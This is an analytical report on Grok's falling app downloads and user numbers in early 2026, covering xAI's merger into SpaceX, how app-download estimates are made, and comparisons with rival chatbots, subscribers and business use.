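# Grok's falling downloads in early 2026 and the departures from SpaceXAI

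## Grok, xAI and the merger with SpaceX

Grok is the AI chatbot of xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought in February 2026. In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that downloads of the Grok phone app had fallen from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to a summary by Social Media Today. The same month, The Information reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok had left since the purchase.

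Grok's downloads fell in early 2026, and people who had built it left SpaceXAI. The two may be connected, with staff leaving because the product was failing, but that depends on what the numbers measure and on what else was happening to the company that spring.

### The chatbot and the ways people reach it

Grok is a chatbot that responds to typed or spoken questions and makes pictures and short videos on request. The language models that generate its responses are also called Grok. xAI released the first of these models in November 2023 and had reached Grok 4.3 by April 2026.

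People use Grok mainly through X (formerly Twitter), the website grok.com and a separate mobile app. xAI opened Grok to some paying X subscribers in late 2023 and to everyone on X, within limits, in December 2024. The website and an iPhone app followed. The iPhone app became available worldwide on 9 January 2025 and an Android version began to appear that February, so the app was only about a year old when its downloads peaked. Grok also runs in Tesla's cars, and software developers can build its models into their own products.

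Figures about "Grok" often cover only one or two of these routes. X displays the Grok button prominently, but estimates of app downloads miss people who use Grok only through that button, even if they use it every day. They also miss people who only use grok.com in a browser.

Monthly downloads count new installations of the app from an app store. The January total includes people who installed Grok, made one picture and forgot about it, while someone who installed it in 2025 and has used it daily since adds nothing to the total for April 2026.

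An active user is a person who used a product at least once in a given period, usually a day or a month, though companies' exact definitions vary. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for prospective shareholders, defines monthly active users as people with a registered account who used Grok or X, in a browser or a mobile app, during the previous 30 days. The company tries to avoid counting people twice if they use both. This total includes people who use X but never Grok, but the company also separately tracks the people who used Grok's AI features.

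Paying subscribers pay a regular fee for better models or higher limits. SpaceX listed four tiers of Grok subscription (basic, SuperGrok Lite, SuperGrok and SuperGrok Heavy) and used a price of $30 a month for SuperGrok in rich countries. But the paid plans on X also include priority use of Grok, so a count of SuperGrok customers alone would miss people who pay for Grok through X.

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. Engineers feed the model enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjust its internal settings so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Musk said that Grok 3, released in February 2025, took ten times the computing power of Grok 2. xAI trained it in a data centre with around 200,000 specialised chips. After pre-training, further training teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and only then does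 the company release it to users.

### From start-up to division of SpaceX

Musk founded xAI on 9 March 2023 with 11 researchers, including chief engineer Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at Google DeepMind. Musk had earlier co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and left its board in 2018. xAI was meant to build a rival chatbot, which Musk described as "truth-seeking" and less politically correct. A $6 billion round in December 2024 brought its total funding to more than $12 billion.

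On 28 March 2025, xAI bought X Corp., the owner of the social network X, which Musk had acquired in October 2022. The all-stock deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, net of $12 billion in debt. It gave Grok a live stream of posts to draw on and access to X's users. The combined company, X.AI Holdings, took on X's debt.

SpaceX then bought xAI, which by then included X, on 2 February 2026, again for stock. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. The xAI figure was more than double the $113 billion at which xAI and X had been valued together ten months earlier. Neither price is very good evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid, because Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal. SpaceX itself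 describes both mergers as transactions between companies "under common control".

The Deep Dive (2026), citing a source familiar with the transaction, reported that each xAI share was exchanged for 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, and that some xAI executives could take $75.46 in cash instead. If the cash and the stock were meant to be worth the same, a SpaceX share was worth about $527 in February, or about $105 after adjusting for the five-for-one split in May. In June SpaceX planned to sell new shares to the public at $135, so an xAI shareholder who took stock in the merger was by then about 28 per cent better off, at least on paper.

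Musk said the purpose of the deal was computing in space. SpaceX's rockets would carry AI data centres into orbit, where sunlight would power them. In a post on SpaceX's website, which SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI* (2026) covered the same day, he wrote of building the "most ambitious, vertically-integrated innovation engine on (and off) Earth". Two days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described the merger as a lifeline for a company with billions of dollars of debt, well-funded rivals and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. Regulators were also looking into sexualised images that xAI's chatbot had spread.

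The two explanations can both be true, but the accounts make the second hard to dismiss. SpaceX expected to put its first AI satellites into orbit in 2028 at the earliest, but the need for money was immediate. The company's AI segment, which covers the data centres, Grok and X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. The Starlink satellite internet service and the related connectivity business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion that year, and the rocket business lost about $0.7 billion. Without the AI segment, SpaceX would have had an operating profit of roughly $3.8 billion instead of a loss of $2.6 billion.

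The gap widened after the merger. In the first three months of 2026, the AI segment had revenue of $818 million and lost almost $2.5 billion. It accounted for $7.7 billion of the roughly $10.1 billion SpaceX spent on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets. The segment also includes advertising on X, so none of these figures is for Grok alone.

The company has changed its name twice since the merger. In May 2026 Musk announced that xAI would no longer be a separate company and that Grok and X would become the AI division of SpaceX. The Information used the new name, SpaceXAI, in a headline that month, but it became official only in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). After President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", an X user asked Musk whether SpaceXAI might become SpaceXSI, and Musk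 agreed. The business has been called SpaceX Super Intelligence since October. The name "xAI" fits events before May 2026, and "SpaceXAI" fits later ones.

### The June share sale

Bad news about Grok and its makers mattered more than it ordinarily would have because SpaceX, private since Musk founded it in 2002, was preparing in early 2026 to sell shares to the public. On the day the merger was announced, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) linked it to the coming share sale. A company planning such a sale must file an S-1 with the US securities regulator, setting out its finances, plans and risks. SpaceX's became public on 20 May, the same month as the two reports about Grok.

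The sale took place on 12 June and was the largest in history, valuing SpaceX at $1.77 trillion. In its filing of 3 June, the company had offered 555,555,555 shares at an expected $135 each, or about $75 billion in all. Outside investors gained little say in how the company is run, because some of Musk's shares carry ten votes each. SpaceX calculated that he would hold about 82 per cent of the voting power after the sale.

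Investors who took the company's description at face value were mainly buying a stake in AI. *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) led with the biggest number in the filing. AI made up 93 per cent of that total, as Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) pointed out the next day. The Oman Observer explained that a total addressable market is the revenue a company could have if it captured an entire market, and is neither a forecast nor a valuation. It does show what a company wants investors to focus on, which in this case was AI rather than Starlink, the source of $11.4 billion of SpaceX's $18.7 billion of revenue in 2025.

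SpaceX explained how it had arrived at each part of the total:

| Market | Estimate | Share of total | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | $370 billion | 1% | Spacecraft, launches, satellite operations and navigation services |
| Connectivity | $1.6 trillion | 6% | Internet and mobile connections for homes, businesses and phones |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | 8% | Rent on 104 million AI chips in 2030, at $3.33 an hour and 80% use |
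| Consumer AI subscriptions | $760 billion | 3% | About $12 a month from every person aged ten or over, outside China and Russia |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion | 2% | All digital advertising spending in the world in 2025 |
| Enterprise applications | $22.7 trillion | 80% | An outside estimate of the entire digital economy in 2026 |

The last row accounts for most of the total, and its estimate is very generous. The $22.7 trillion comes from the Digital Cooperation Organization, whose definition of the digital economy covers activity that digital technology makes possible or significantly improves, including cloud services, internet connections, devices, cybersecurity and robots as well as AI. SpaceX counted all of it as a potential market for business AI software. Macrohard, the product it named as an example, was still in development. An investor could exclude most of that row and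 still see a large market, but the 93 per cent figure would no longer hold.

The Grok app belongs mostly in the row for consumer subscriptions, about 3 per cent of the total, so even a severe fall in downloads affected only a small part of what SpaceX was promising. The departures were potentially a bigger problem, because a business that wants to sell AI to companies needs competitive models. SpaceX listed among its risks that it depends on recruiting and keeping people with advanced engineering skills, for whom competition is intense.

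## How the download figure was made and what it counts

The Wall Street Journal published the download figures late on Monday 11 May 2026, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI effort is flopping as he rents out data centers*. Georgia Wells reported in the article that Grok lagged far behind its main competitors, and questioned whether it could still catch up. SpaceX had just agreed to rent a whole data centre to one of those competitors, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Some of the evidence came from surveys of consumers and businesses, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Is Coke, Grok Is RC Cola* notes that the download figures came from AppMagic, which estimates how often people install phone apps.

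January's figure is "more than" 20 million, so the calculated fall is a minimum. A drop from exactly 20 million to April's 8.3 million is 58.5 per cent, and a drop from 22 million would be 62 per cent. Daily averages are a slightly fairer comparison because January is a day longer than April. They fell from at least 645,000 to about 277,000, or by at least 57 per cent. Social Media Today reasonably rounded the fall to "nearly 60%". AppMagic's method and the choice of January as the starting month need more checking.

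### From chart positions to downloads

Apple and Google do not publish download counts for individual apps. AppTweak, which sells estimates, admits that no outsider can be perfectly accurate for that reason. SpaceX can look up the real numbers for Grok, but neither the company nor Musk responded to the Journal's requests for comment, so the article relied on AppMagic's estimate.

AppMagic competes with Appfigures, Apptopia and Sensor Tower, among others. These firms start from public app store data, especially the charts that rank the most downloaded apps in each country. Apptopia's software checks the stores every hour and records 35 pieces of information, such as rank, ratings and price, in each of more than 50 countries, according to the company's *How do you calculate your downloads and revenue estimates?*.

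The charts rank apps by downloads but don't show how many downloads each app had. To estimate those numbers from the ranks, the firms need actual download counts for some of the apps in the charts, which they get from developers who agree to share them. Apptopia has such data from more than 225,000 apps, and Appfigures has it from hundreds of thousands.

The next step is to fit a curve. App Annie, an early seller of download estimates, described the basic method to PocketGamer.biz as plotting rank against downloads for apps whose real numbers are known, then using statistics to estimate the rest.

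An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that on one day, in one country, the shared data fit the formula

downloads = 400,000 ÷ rank^0.8

The top app would then have 400,000 downloads, the tenth about 63,000 and the twentieth about 36,000. If Grok was tenth that day, the firm would estimate that it had about 63,000 downloads, even though nobody had given the firm any download data for Grok. The firm would repeat the calculation for every country, both stores and every day of the month, then add up the results.

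Real models are more complicated. Apptopia builds thousands of them, and Appfigures says it has made more than 100 major updates to its own, partly to keep up with market changes such as the 2023 boom in AI apps. Appfigures also never publishes a developer's real numbers as its "estimate", so even its figure for an app that shares its data comes from a model.

AppMagic's method looks much the same, judging by its own description on the software directory SourceForge. The company collects public information from Apple's and Google's stores, adds download and revenue figures from some publishers, and builds a mathematical model that covers the apps at the top of the charts. It calls accuracy its main priority but gives no margin of error.

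### How far to trust the two numbers

January's figure is less certain than April's because this method is less reliable during sudden surges. Near the top of a chart, a small change in rank can mean a large change in downloads. In the invented example, moving from tenth place to fifth adds about 47,000 downloads a day, while moving from twentieth to fifteenth adds fewer than 10,000. An app already in first place cannot rise further, however many more people install it. A curve that fits ordinary days may also fit badly when one app is suddenly in the news.

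The April figure may also include reinstallations. Apple's *View app metrics* explains that developers can see first-time downloads and re-downloads separately. If someone deletes Grok in January and installs it again in April, the second installation is a re-download. AppMagic does not specify in its description whether its totals include re-downloads. If they do, fewer than 8.3 million people were new to the app in April.

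The description mentions only Apple's and Google's stores, so the figure probably leaves out downloads from other Android stores, such as those run by phone makers. This would make the totals for both months too low, but it would change the percentage fall only if people's use of those stores had changed between January and April. Appfigures warns that its estimates omit days when an app has too few downloads in a country to register. The threshold is between one and 100 downloads, so this hardly matters for an app as popular as Grok.

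Apptopia has described its own download estimates as 70 to 90 per cent accurate on average, and more accurate for apps high in the charts. That self-assessment dates from around 2016, and AppMagic's estimates may be more or less accurate, but the range allows a rough test. If the true figure was 30 per cent below AppMagic's estimate in January and 30 per cent above it in April, downloads would still have fallen substantially, from 14 million to 10.8 million, or by 23 per cent. With errors of 10 per cent instead, the fall would be 49 per cent.

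Some of the error probably cancels out when the two totals are compared. If AppMagic overestimates Grok's downloads by 25% every month, both totals are wrong but the percentage fall is right. The percentage fall is therefore likely to be more reliable than either total, unless the January surge distorted the model's estimates.

Other firms also saw a surge in January but disagreed about its size. Similarweb, which measures the use of websites and apps, put Grok's downloads that month at about 16 million, according to Mordi, who writes for the news site Aigazine. That is at least 4 million, or a fifth, below AppMagic's figure, and the gap is at least about half of Grok's total for April. Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* estimated 7 million downloads from Apple's store alone, enough to put Grok in that store's monthly top ten for the first time.

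### January as the starting point

January was an unusual month for Grok because many people installed it while its image-editing tool was in the news for undressing people in photographs. A large fall from that peak might only mean that the excitement had passed. The Journal gave no figures from before the surge, so we can't tell whether April's downloads had returned to normal or fallen below it.

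Similarweb estimated that Grok had about 10 million downloads in November 2025 and 11 million in December, according to an earlier report by Mordi. Kantrowitz's *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) gives Apptopia's figures of around 500,000 downloads a day in late December and close to 1 million a day in early January.

Comparing Similarweb's December figure with AppMagic's April figure is risky because the two firms' estimates differ. For January, Similarweb estimated 16 million downloads and AppMagic estimated 20 million, so Similarweb's December figure is probably also lower than AppMagic's would be. As one way to correct for this, the table includes Similarweb's December figure raised by a quarter, which is the size of the January gap.

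| Starting point | Source of estimate | Downloads | Change by April (AppMagic's 8.3 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | AppMagic | More than 20 million | Down at least 58.5% |
| Late December 2025 | Apptopia | About 500,000 a day | Down 45% |
| December 2025, adjusted | Similarweb, raised by a quarter | About 13.8 million | Down 40% |
| December 2025 | Similarweb | About 11 million | Down 25% |
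| November 2025 | Similarweb | About 10 million | Down 17% |

April downloads were below the earlier level in every row, so Grok had probably lost more than its January gains. But between about two fifths and three quarters of the headline fall from January was only a return to the December level as the surge passed, depending on which December estimate is more accurate.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that remainder. First, December is a high starting point. *Downloads Down, Revenue Up* (Ariel, 2026), one of Appfigures' monthly rankings, noted a holiday surge in downloads across the leading apps. Second, the January rush may have included people who installed Grok because of the news but would otherwise have installed it in the spring, which would lower April's total. The published estimates do not show how many such people there were.

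Mordi had been more optimistic in early 2026, describing January as Grok's fourth straight month of growth and not a one-off spike. That fairly described the numbers up to then, but the growth did not last through the spring.

Grok's downloads in early 2026 can look good if different dates are compared. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* found that US downloads were 29 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the last quarter of 2025, and called the signs "positive". This does not contradict the Journal, because Apptopia's quarter includes the January surge, ends just before April and covers only the United States.

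The Journal also gave no figures for February or March, so it is unclear whether downloads collapsed as soon as xAI restricted the image tool or declined gradually over three months. A sudden collapse would point to the restrictions as the main cause, while a gradual decline would leave more room for other explanations, such as better competitors.

Little data is available after April. In early June, AppGoblin's *Grok*, a page from a small tracking service, showed about 5.9 million installations from Apple's store in a month. That is only 16 per cent below Appfigures' estimate for the same store in January, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than half across both stores by April. Android downloads might have fallen much further than iPhone downloads, or the iPhone app might have recovered in May. More likely, the two services' estimates are not comparable, and AppGoblin's figure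 is too weak as evidence to show a recovery.

### ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude over the same months

Appfigures' monthly rankings make it possible to check whether Grok's downloads fell because people were installing fewer apps of every kind or because interest in chatbots was fading. The rankings cover Apple's App Store and Google Play worldwide. The numbers below are in millions, and a dash means there is no figure for that month.

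| Month | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Ten most downloaded apps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 49.6 | 35.7 | – | 320 |
| January 2026 | 56 | 32 | – | 338 |
| February 2026 | 51 | 27 | – | 297 |
| March 2026 | 55 | – | – | 327 |
| April 2026 | 53 | 32 | 20 | 307 |
| May 2026 | 61 | About 32 | Slightly below April | 318 |

Grok's downloads fell by at least 58.5 per cent between January and April. Over the same period, ChatGPT's fell by about 5 per cent, those of Google's Gemini did not change, and the total for the ten most downloaded apps fell by 9 per cent. If Grok's downloads had also fallen by 9 per cent, it would have had about 18 million in April instead of 8.3 million.

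Some of the smaller monthly changes are due to months having different lengths. ChatGPT appears to have had 5 million fewer downloads in February than in January, but its daily average was almost exactly the same. In *Locked at the Top*, Ariel (2026) made the same point about the ten leading apps as a group.

A general loss of interest in chatbots cannot explain Grok's falling downloads, because the wider market was growing. Downloads of AI assistants in the first quarter of 2026 were 60 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Global IAP revenue hits $43.5B in Q1 2026*. ChatGPT's downloads then rose 15 per cent to 61 million in May, according to Ariel's *Google’s Got What Everyone Needs* (2026).

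Claude's downloads rose while Grok's fell. On 28 February, Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's US store for the first time, according to Apptopia (2026). A month later, Apptopia reported that Claude's March downloads, apparently in the United States alone, had reached 7.4 million, nearly three times February's total. Ariel's *AI Took Three of the Top Ten App Download Spots in April* (2026) reported that Claude had about 20 million downloads worldwide that month and entered the overall top ten for the first time. That was more than twice AppMagic's figure for Grok. By May, Claude was just outside the top ten again.

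Download totals do not show whether Claude took Grok's new users. The timing fits, but the totals do not identify who downloaded each app, and many people have more than one chatbot on their phones. ChatGPT and Gemini held roughly steady while Claude grew, so Claude could have grown without taking users from Grok. Anthropic was also paying for advertising. Apptopia attributed most of Claude's rise up to the beginning of March to product improvements and app-install campaigns, and less to public sympathy during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

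### Grok on X and on the web

AppMagic's figure covers only the separate Grok app, not the use of Grok on X or on its website. But promotion on X still affects the figure. When the app reached the United States in January 2025, Musk and others promoted it on X, and X sent users a notification about it. Appfigures' *Elon's ChatGPT Competitor Finally Got Its Own App* reports that, without paid advertisements, the app had 184,000 downloads from Apple's US store in its first week, compared with 96,000 for Claude in its first week. Downloads can therefore rise or fall with promotion on X, even if people like Grok just as much as before.

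Daily visits to Grok's website also fell between March and April 2026, according to Similarweb data reported in Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026). If many people had switched from the app to the website, the fall in downloads would exaggerate Grok's decline, but the drop in visits suggests that they didn't. Neither measure counts people who use Grok only inside X.

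## Active users, paying subscribers and business customers

Downloads measure how many people install Grok, not how many keep using it, pay for it or use it at work. Some of those other figures seem to contradict the download data. In the spring of 2026, one research firm found that Grok was losing users, but another found that daily use had jumped, and SpaceX reported that tens of millions more people were using Grok than at the end of 2025.

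### Three counts of Grok's users

Similarweb's figures, which Aaj News reported on 6 May, are the worst for Grok. Apptopia published more favourable figures after SpaceX filed confidentially on 1 April for its share sale. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 1 June, includes the company's own count.

| Measure | Source | Periods compared | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
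| Average daily users of the mobile app, worldwide | Similarweb, via Aaj News | March and April 2026 | 13.9 million to 12.2 million, down 12.5% |
| Average daily visits to the website, worldwide | Similarweb, via Aaj News | March and April 2026 | 10.5 million to 9.3 million, down 11% |
| Daily active use, worldwide | Apptopia | Last quarter of 2025 and first quarter of 2026 | Up 56% |
| Churn among US users | Apptopia | Second quarter of 2025 and first quarter of 2026 | 45% to 36% |
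| Monthly users of Grok's AI features, including on X | SpaceX | 31 December 2025 and 31 March 2026 | About 89 million to 117 million, up 31% |

Most of the conflict is explained by the different periods the figures cover. The Apptopia and SpaceX figures both end at the end of March, and Similarweb's comparison runs from March into April. Grok could easily have had a very good first quarter and then started to shrink.

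Apptopia's 56 per cent figure compares average daily use in the first quarter of 2026 with the average in the previous quarter. The first-quarter average includes the January surge, so it could have risen steeply even if use was already falling by March. But Grok was also growing before the surge. Daily use rose 29 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Apptopia, and the two increases together mean that it roughly doubled in six months.

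The increase in SpaceX's count is harder to attribute to people who only tried Grok in January. The count covers the 30 days ending on each date, so the later figure includes only people who used Grok between 2 and 31 March. It excludes anyone who installed the app in January, edited a few pictures and never came back. More people were using Grok in March than in December, unless SpaceX's records are wrong.

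The 117 million include people who use Grok only through X. SpaceX identifies users from the requests that reach its servers, and someone who presses the Grok button under a post on X once a month counts as much as someone who talks to the chatbot all day. The combined number of people using X or Grok also rose over those three months, from about 520 million to 550 million, and the share who used Grok's features rose from 17 to 21 per cent.

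Apptopia's figures suggest that many of these people rarely or never open the Grok app. By its measure, only 5 per cent of X's app users in the United States also used the Grok app, far below SpaceX's figure of 21 per cent. The two figures differ in geography and method, but one would expect about this gap if most people who try Grok on X do so without leaving X.

According to Apptopia, the share of the Grok app's US users who also used X fell from 63 to 46 per cent over three quarters, which it took as a sign that Grok could attract people by itself. In February 2026, 82 per cent of Grok's weekly US users were male, compared with 50 per cent for ChatGPT and 45 per cent for Gemini.

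Churn is the share of users in one period who do not return in the next. Apptopia's figures measure use of the app, not cancelled subscriptions. Churn fell over the three quarters between the two readings in the table. It also fell among the heaviest tenth of users by time spent, from 21 to about 15 per cent, and their average daily time in the app rose from roughly 58 minutes to nearly two hours.

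Apptopia concluded that Grok was turning casual users into committed ones. That may be right, but it is hard to judge from the first quarter, because many of the people who arrived in January had barely had time to leave, and those who stopped using Grok in April would not affect the figure. Even after the improvement, Grok was losing more than a third of its US users from one period to the next, a level Apptopia called high.

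### The fall from second place to fifth

In January, Grok had more daily app users than any chatbot except ChatGPT. By April it had fallen to fifth, behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

Much of Grok's decline relative to its rivals came from their growth. Between March and April, Claude went from 16 million daily app users to 23 million, and Gemini from 12.4 million to 14.8 million. Gemini would have overtaken Grok in April even if Grok had kept all 13.9 million of its March users.

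The apps ranked below ChatGPT also had similar numbers of daily users. ChatGPT had 244.9 million daily app users in April, about 20 times as many as Grok, which was not a close competitor even when it ranked second in January. The gap was similar on the web, where ChatGPT had 183.7 million daily visits, Gemini had 92.1 million and Grok had 9.3 million.

Similarweb also found that Grok's daily app users in the United States fell by 15.6 per cent, from 1.4 million to 1.1 million. The rounded numbers imply a fall of about a fifth, presumably because Similarweb calculated the percentage before rounding. By either figure, Grok lost users faster in the US than worldwide.

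Grok still had 83.5 per cent more daily app users in April 2026 than a year earlier, and 42.4 per cent more web visits. The app was only a few months old in April 2025, so strong growth is not very surprising.

### How users can increase while downloads fall

The number of people using an app depends on how many join and how many leave. Downloads affect only how many join, and they take time to show up in the total. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

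Suppose that an app has 40 million monthly users. Each month it loses 20 per cent of them, and 40 per cent of that month's downloads turn into new users. Then

users next month = 0.8 × users this month + 0.4 × downloads

With 20 million downloads a month, the app gains and loses 8 million users, so the total stays at 40 million. If downloads drop to 8.3 million, it still loses 8 million users in the first month but gains only 3.3 million, so the total falls to about 35.3 million.

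That is a 12 per cent drop in users after a 58.5 per cent drop in downloads. If downloads stay at 8.3 million, the number of users keeps falling, to 28.6 million after three months and 18.2 million after a year. It gradually approaches 16.6 million, where the 20 per cent of users who leave equal the 3.3 million people who join. Users eventually fall by the same percentage as downloads, but more slowly.

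The first month's drop in the example is close to the 12.5 per cent that Similarweb measured for Grok, but this is a coincidence. The example uses round numbers and monthly users, while Similarweb counts daily users, and nobody outside SpaceX knows what share of Grok's downloads turn into regular use.

A second example applies the same invented rates to a smaller app with a temporary surge. The app starts with 22 million users, the steady level for 11 million downloads a month. Its downloads for December, January and April are similar to the published estimates for Grok, and those for February and March are invented.

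| Month | Downloads | Users lost | New users kept | Users at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 11 million | 4.4 million | 4.4 million | 22.0 million |
| January | 20 million | 4.4 million | 8.0 million | 25.6 million |
| February | 15 million | 5.1 million | 6.0 million | 26.5 million |
| March | 11 million | 5.3 million | 4.4 million | 25.6 million |
| April | 8.3 million | 5.1 million | 3.3 million | 23.8 million |

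Grok's downloads fell by a quarter in February 2026, but its number of users still rose. In March the app had 16 per cent more users than in December, although downloads had returned to their December level. It then lost 7 per cent of its users in April, by which time downloads had fallen 58.5 per cent since January.

In this example, a surge in downloads alone cannot produce increases as large as Apptopia's 56 per cent or SpaceX's 31 per cent. Grok was already growing before January, its US churn was falling, and SpaceX's total includes people who use Grok through X without installing anything. The April fall in Similarweb's figures was also steeper than the 7 per cent in the table, which might mean that people who came in January were quicker to leave than earlier users.

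Churn heavily affects how far the total would eventually fall. Apptopia does not specify in its post whether the 36 per cent loss is monthly or quarterly. If it is quarterly, the monthly loss is about 14 per cent, and 8.3 million downloads would support about 24 million users in the example. If it is monthly, they would support only about 9 million.

Barchart's *Why Grok Could Be a Reason to Stay Away* cites estimates for April and May 2026 from Sensor Tower, another app-tracking firm. Grok's downloads were 22 per cent lower than a year earlier, and its monthly users were 5 per cent lower than in the previous quarter. Together with Similarweb's figures, these estimates mean that fewer people were installing Grok than in the spring of 2025, but far more were using it. The year-on-year comparison excludes the January surge, so it supports the view that downloads had fallen below their earlier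 level and not just returned to it.

The growth that SpaceX reported up to March is consistent with the download figures, because it mostly reflects people who had joined earlier. If downloads stayed as low as in April, Grok would need to keep many more of its existing users, or gain more users inside X, to avoid shrinking.

### Who pays for Grok

Very few people pay for Grok, and the share did not change measurably in the year to spring 2026. A Recon Analytics survey of more than 260,000 American consumers and workers who use AI found that 0.174 per cent paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 0.173 per cent a year earlier (cited in the Journal's article, reproduced in Low, 2026, *Grok AI Lags So Far Behind Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini*).

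In a sample of 260,000, that is about 450 people, and the increase over the year is roughly three people. Chance alone could easily move the count by 40 in either direction, so the survey cannot distinguish a small rise from a small fall. The Journal published its article on 11 May, less than six weeks into the quarter. If the 260,000 responses were collected over a longer period than that, the uncertainty is greater.

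The comparison with ChatGPT does not depend on such small differences. More than 6 per cent of respondents paid for ChatGPT, at least 34 times as many as paid for Grok.

Recon surveyed people who use AI, so if that group grew during the year, the number paying for Grok could have grown even though the share stayed flat. Some respondents with a paid X plan may also not have counted it as paying for Grok.

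SpaceX had about 6.3 million paying subscribers, according to Social Media Today's summary of the company's S-1. Of those, 1.9 million had a SuperGrok plan and 4.4 million had X Premium or Premium+.

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Top analyst*, divided the 1.9 million subscribers by Grok's 117 million monthly users and found that 1.6 per cent were paying. ChatGPT's share in 2025 was roughly 5 per cent. If every subscriber to the X plans also used Grok and counted as a paying customer, Grok's share would be 5.4 per cent, about the same as ChatGPT's. But people also buy X Premium for other reasons, so the actual share is probably well below that.

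The 1.6 per cent is also low partly because many of the 117 million use Grok as a free extra on a social network. A person who asks it about a post once a month has little reason to buy a subscription. Kyle Poyar, a former operating partner at the venture capital firm OpenView, made a similar point to Osmonbekov, arguing that people who don't use Grok at least weekly for something valuable will probably never pay for it. Vineet Kumar, a marketing professor who studies free products with paid upgrades, added that a very generous free version attracts more users but gives them less reason to upgrade.

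This explains some of the gap with ChatGPT, but it is little comfort to SpaceX, because promotion on X can attract a very large number of users without producing many customers. Keith Snyder, an analyst at the Center for Financial Research and Analysis, blamed the product itself. He told Osmonbekov that OpenAI and Anthropic had more sophisticated models, so people had little reason to choose Grok.

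### Use by businesses

Businesses were using Grok a little more in March 2026 than a year earlier, though it remained far behind its rivals, according to an Enterprise Technology Research (ETR) survey of about 500 people that the Journal also cited. ETR asked whether respondents' companies were using each product and planned to continue.

| Product | Year earlier | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 21% | 48% |
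| Gemini | 27% | 40% |
| Grok | 4% | 7% |

Grok's increase is large relative to its starting point, but it amounts to a change from about 20 respondents to about 35, assuming ETR's sample was the same size in both years. That difference is only just larger than chance would usually produce. Claude gained 27 percentage points over the same year, nine times as much as Grok. Erik Bradley, ETR's research director, described Grok as barely growing within large organisations.

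Grok's business share rose between March 2025 and March 2026, according to ETR's survey, although its app downloads began falling after January 2026. This is a reason not to treat downloads as a measure of all Grok use. Companies can buy business subscriptions or build the models into their own software, so an employee may use Grok without visiting an app store. However, the survey period and the fall in downloads overlap only briefly. The survey ended before April, so it cannot show whether business use held up that spring.

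Osmonbekov reported in June that 3 per cent of businesses had adopted xAI's products, compared with 40 per cent each for Anthropic and OpenAI. The figures come from Ramp, which sells company payment cards and tracks AI adoption. The difference from ETR's 7 per cent in March does not show that Grok's share fell, because ETR relied on what people reported about their companies' use and Ramp measures adoption among a different set of businesses. Grok was far below the leaders in both measures.

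Testifying in late April in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk called xAI "the smallest of the AI companies", according to the Journal. He had an interest in making it sound small in court, but the survey data also place it last among the main American developers.

Business customers account for much of the money in AI. The Journal described coding assistants as the most competitive part of the market and said companies' adoption of them was driving rapid revenue growth. Although the surveys gave less reason for optimism about Grok, Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the hosting company Vercel, said his customers' developers often switched quickly between models and might adopt Grok if one of its next models performed better. Such switching also means that any lead in business use, including one Grok might gain, can disappear quickly.

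### Revenue, and what SpaceX has reported since March

SpaceX's AI division spent about three dollars for every dollar of revenue in 2025, and about four in the first quarter of 2026. Most of its $3.2 billion in revenue for 2025 came from X. Advertising on X brought in $1.8 billion, according to Social Media Today, which leaves about $1.4 billion for everything else, including X and Grok subscriptions. Combined revenue from those subscriptions grew by $365 million that year.

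If all 1.9 million SuperGrok subscribers had paid $30 a month for a year, SpaceX would have received about $680 million, or about a tenth of the division's $6.4 billion operating loss. Actual subscription revenue could be higher or lower because the $30 price does not apply to every plan or country.

On its earnings call of 4 August, SpaceX (2026) reported revenue of $2.6 billion for the AI division in the second quarter of 2026, more than three times the first quarter's $818 million, and an operating loss of $1.3 billion. But $1.6 billion of the revenue came from new agreements to rent out computing power. Without them, the division took in about $1 billion, perhaps a fifth more than in the first quarter.

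That remaining increase is a modestly good sign for Grok. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, attributed part of the division's growth to subscriptions to Grok and X. People were therefore paying more for the two products combined, even as fewer installed the Grok app. Johnsen did not separate Grok from X, so most of the extra subscription revenue could have come from either. He also said advertising revenue had risen 7 per cent since the first quarter.

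Neither he nor Musk gave a new count of Grok's users or subscribers on the call. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said Starlink had added more than 1.7 million consumer subscribers in the quarter. For Grok, she cited token consumption instead, which she said had tripled soon after the release of Grok 4.5 in July. She also said businesses had responded well to the new model.

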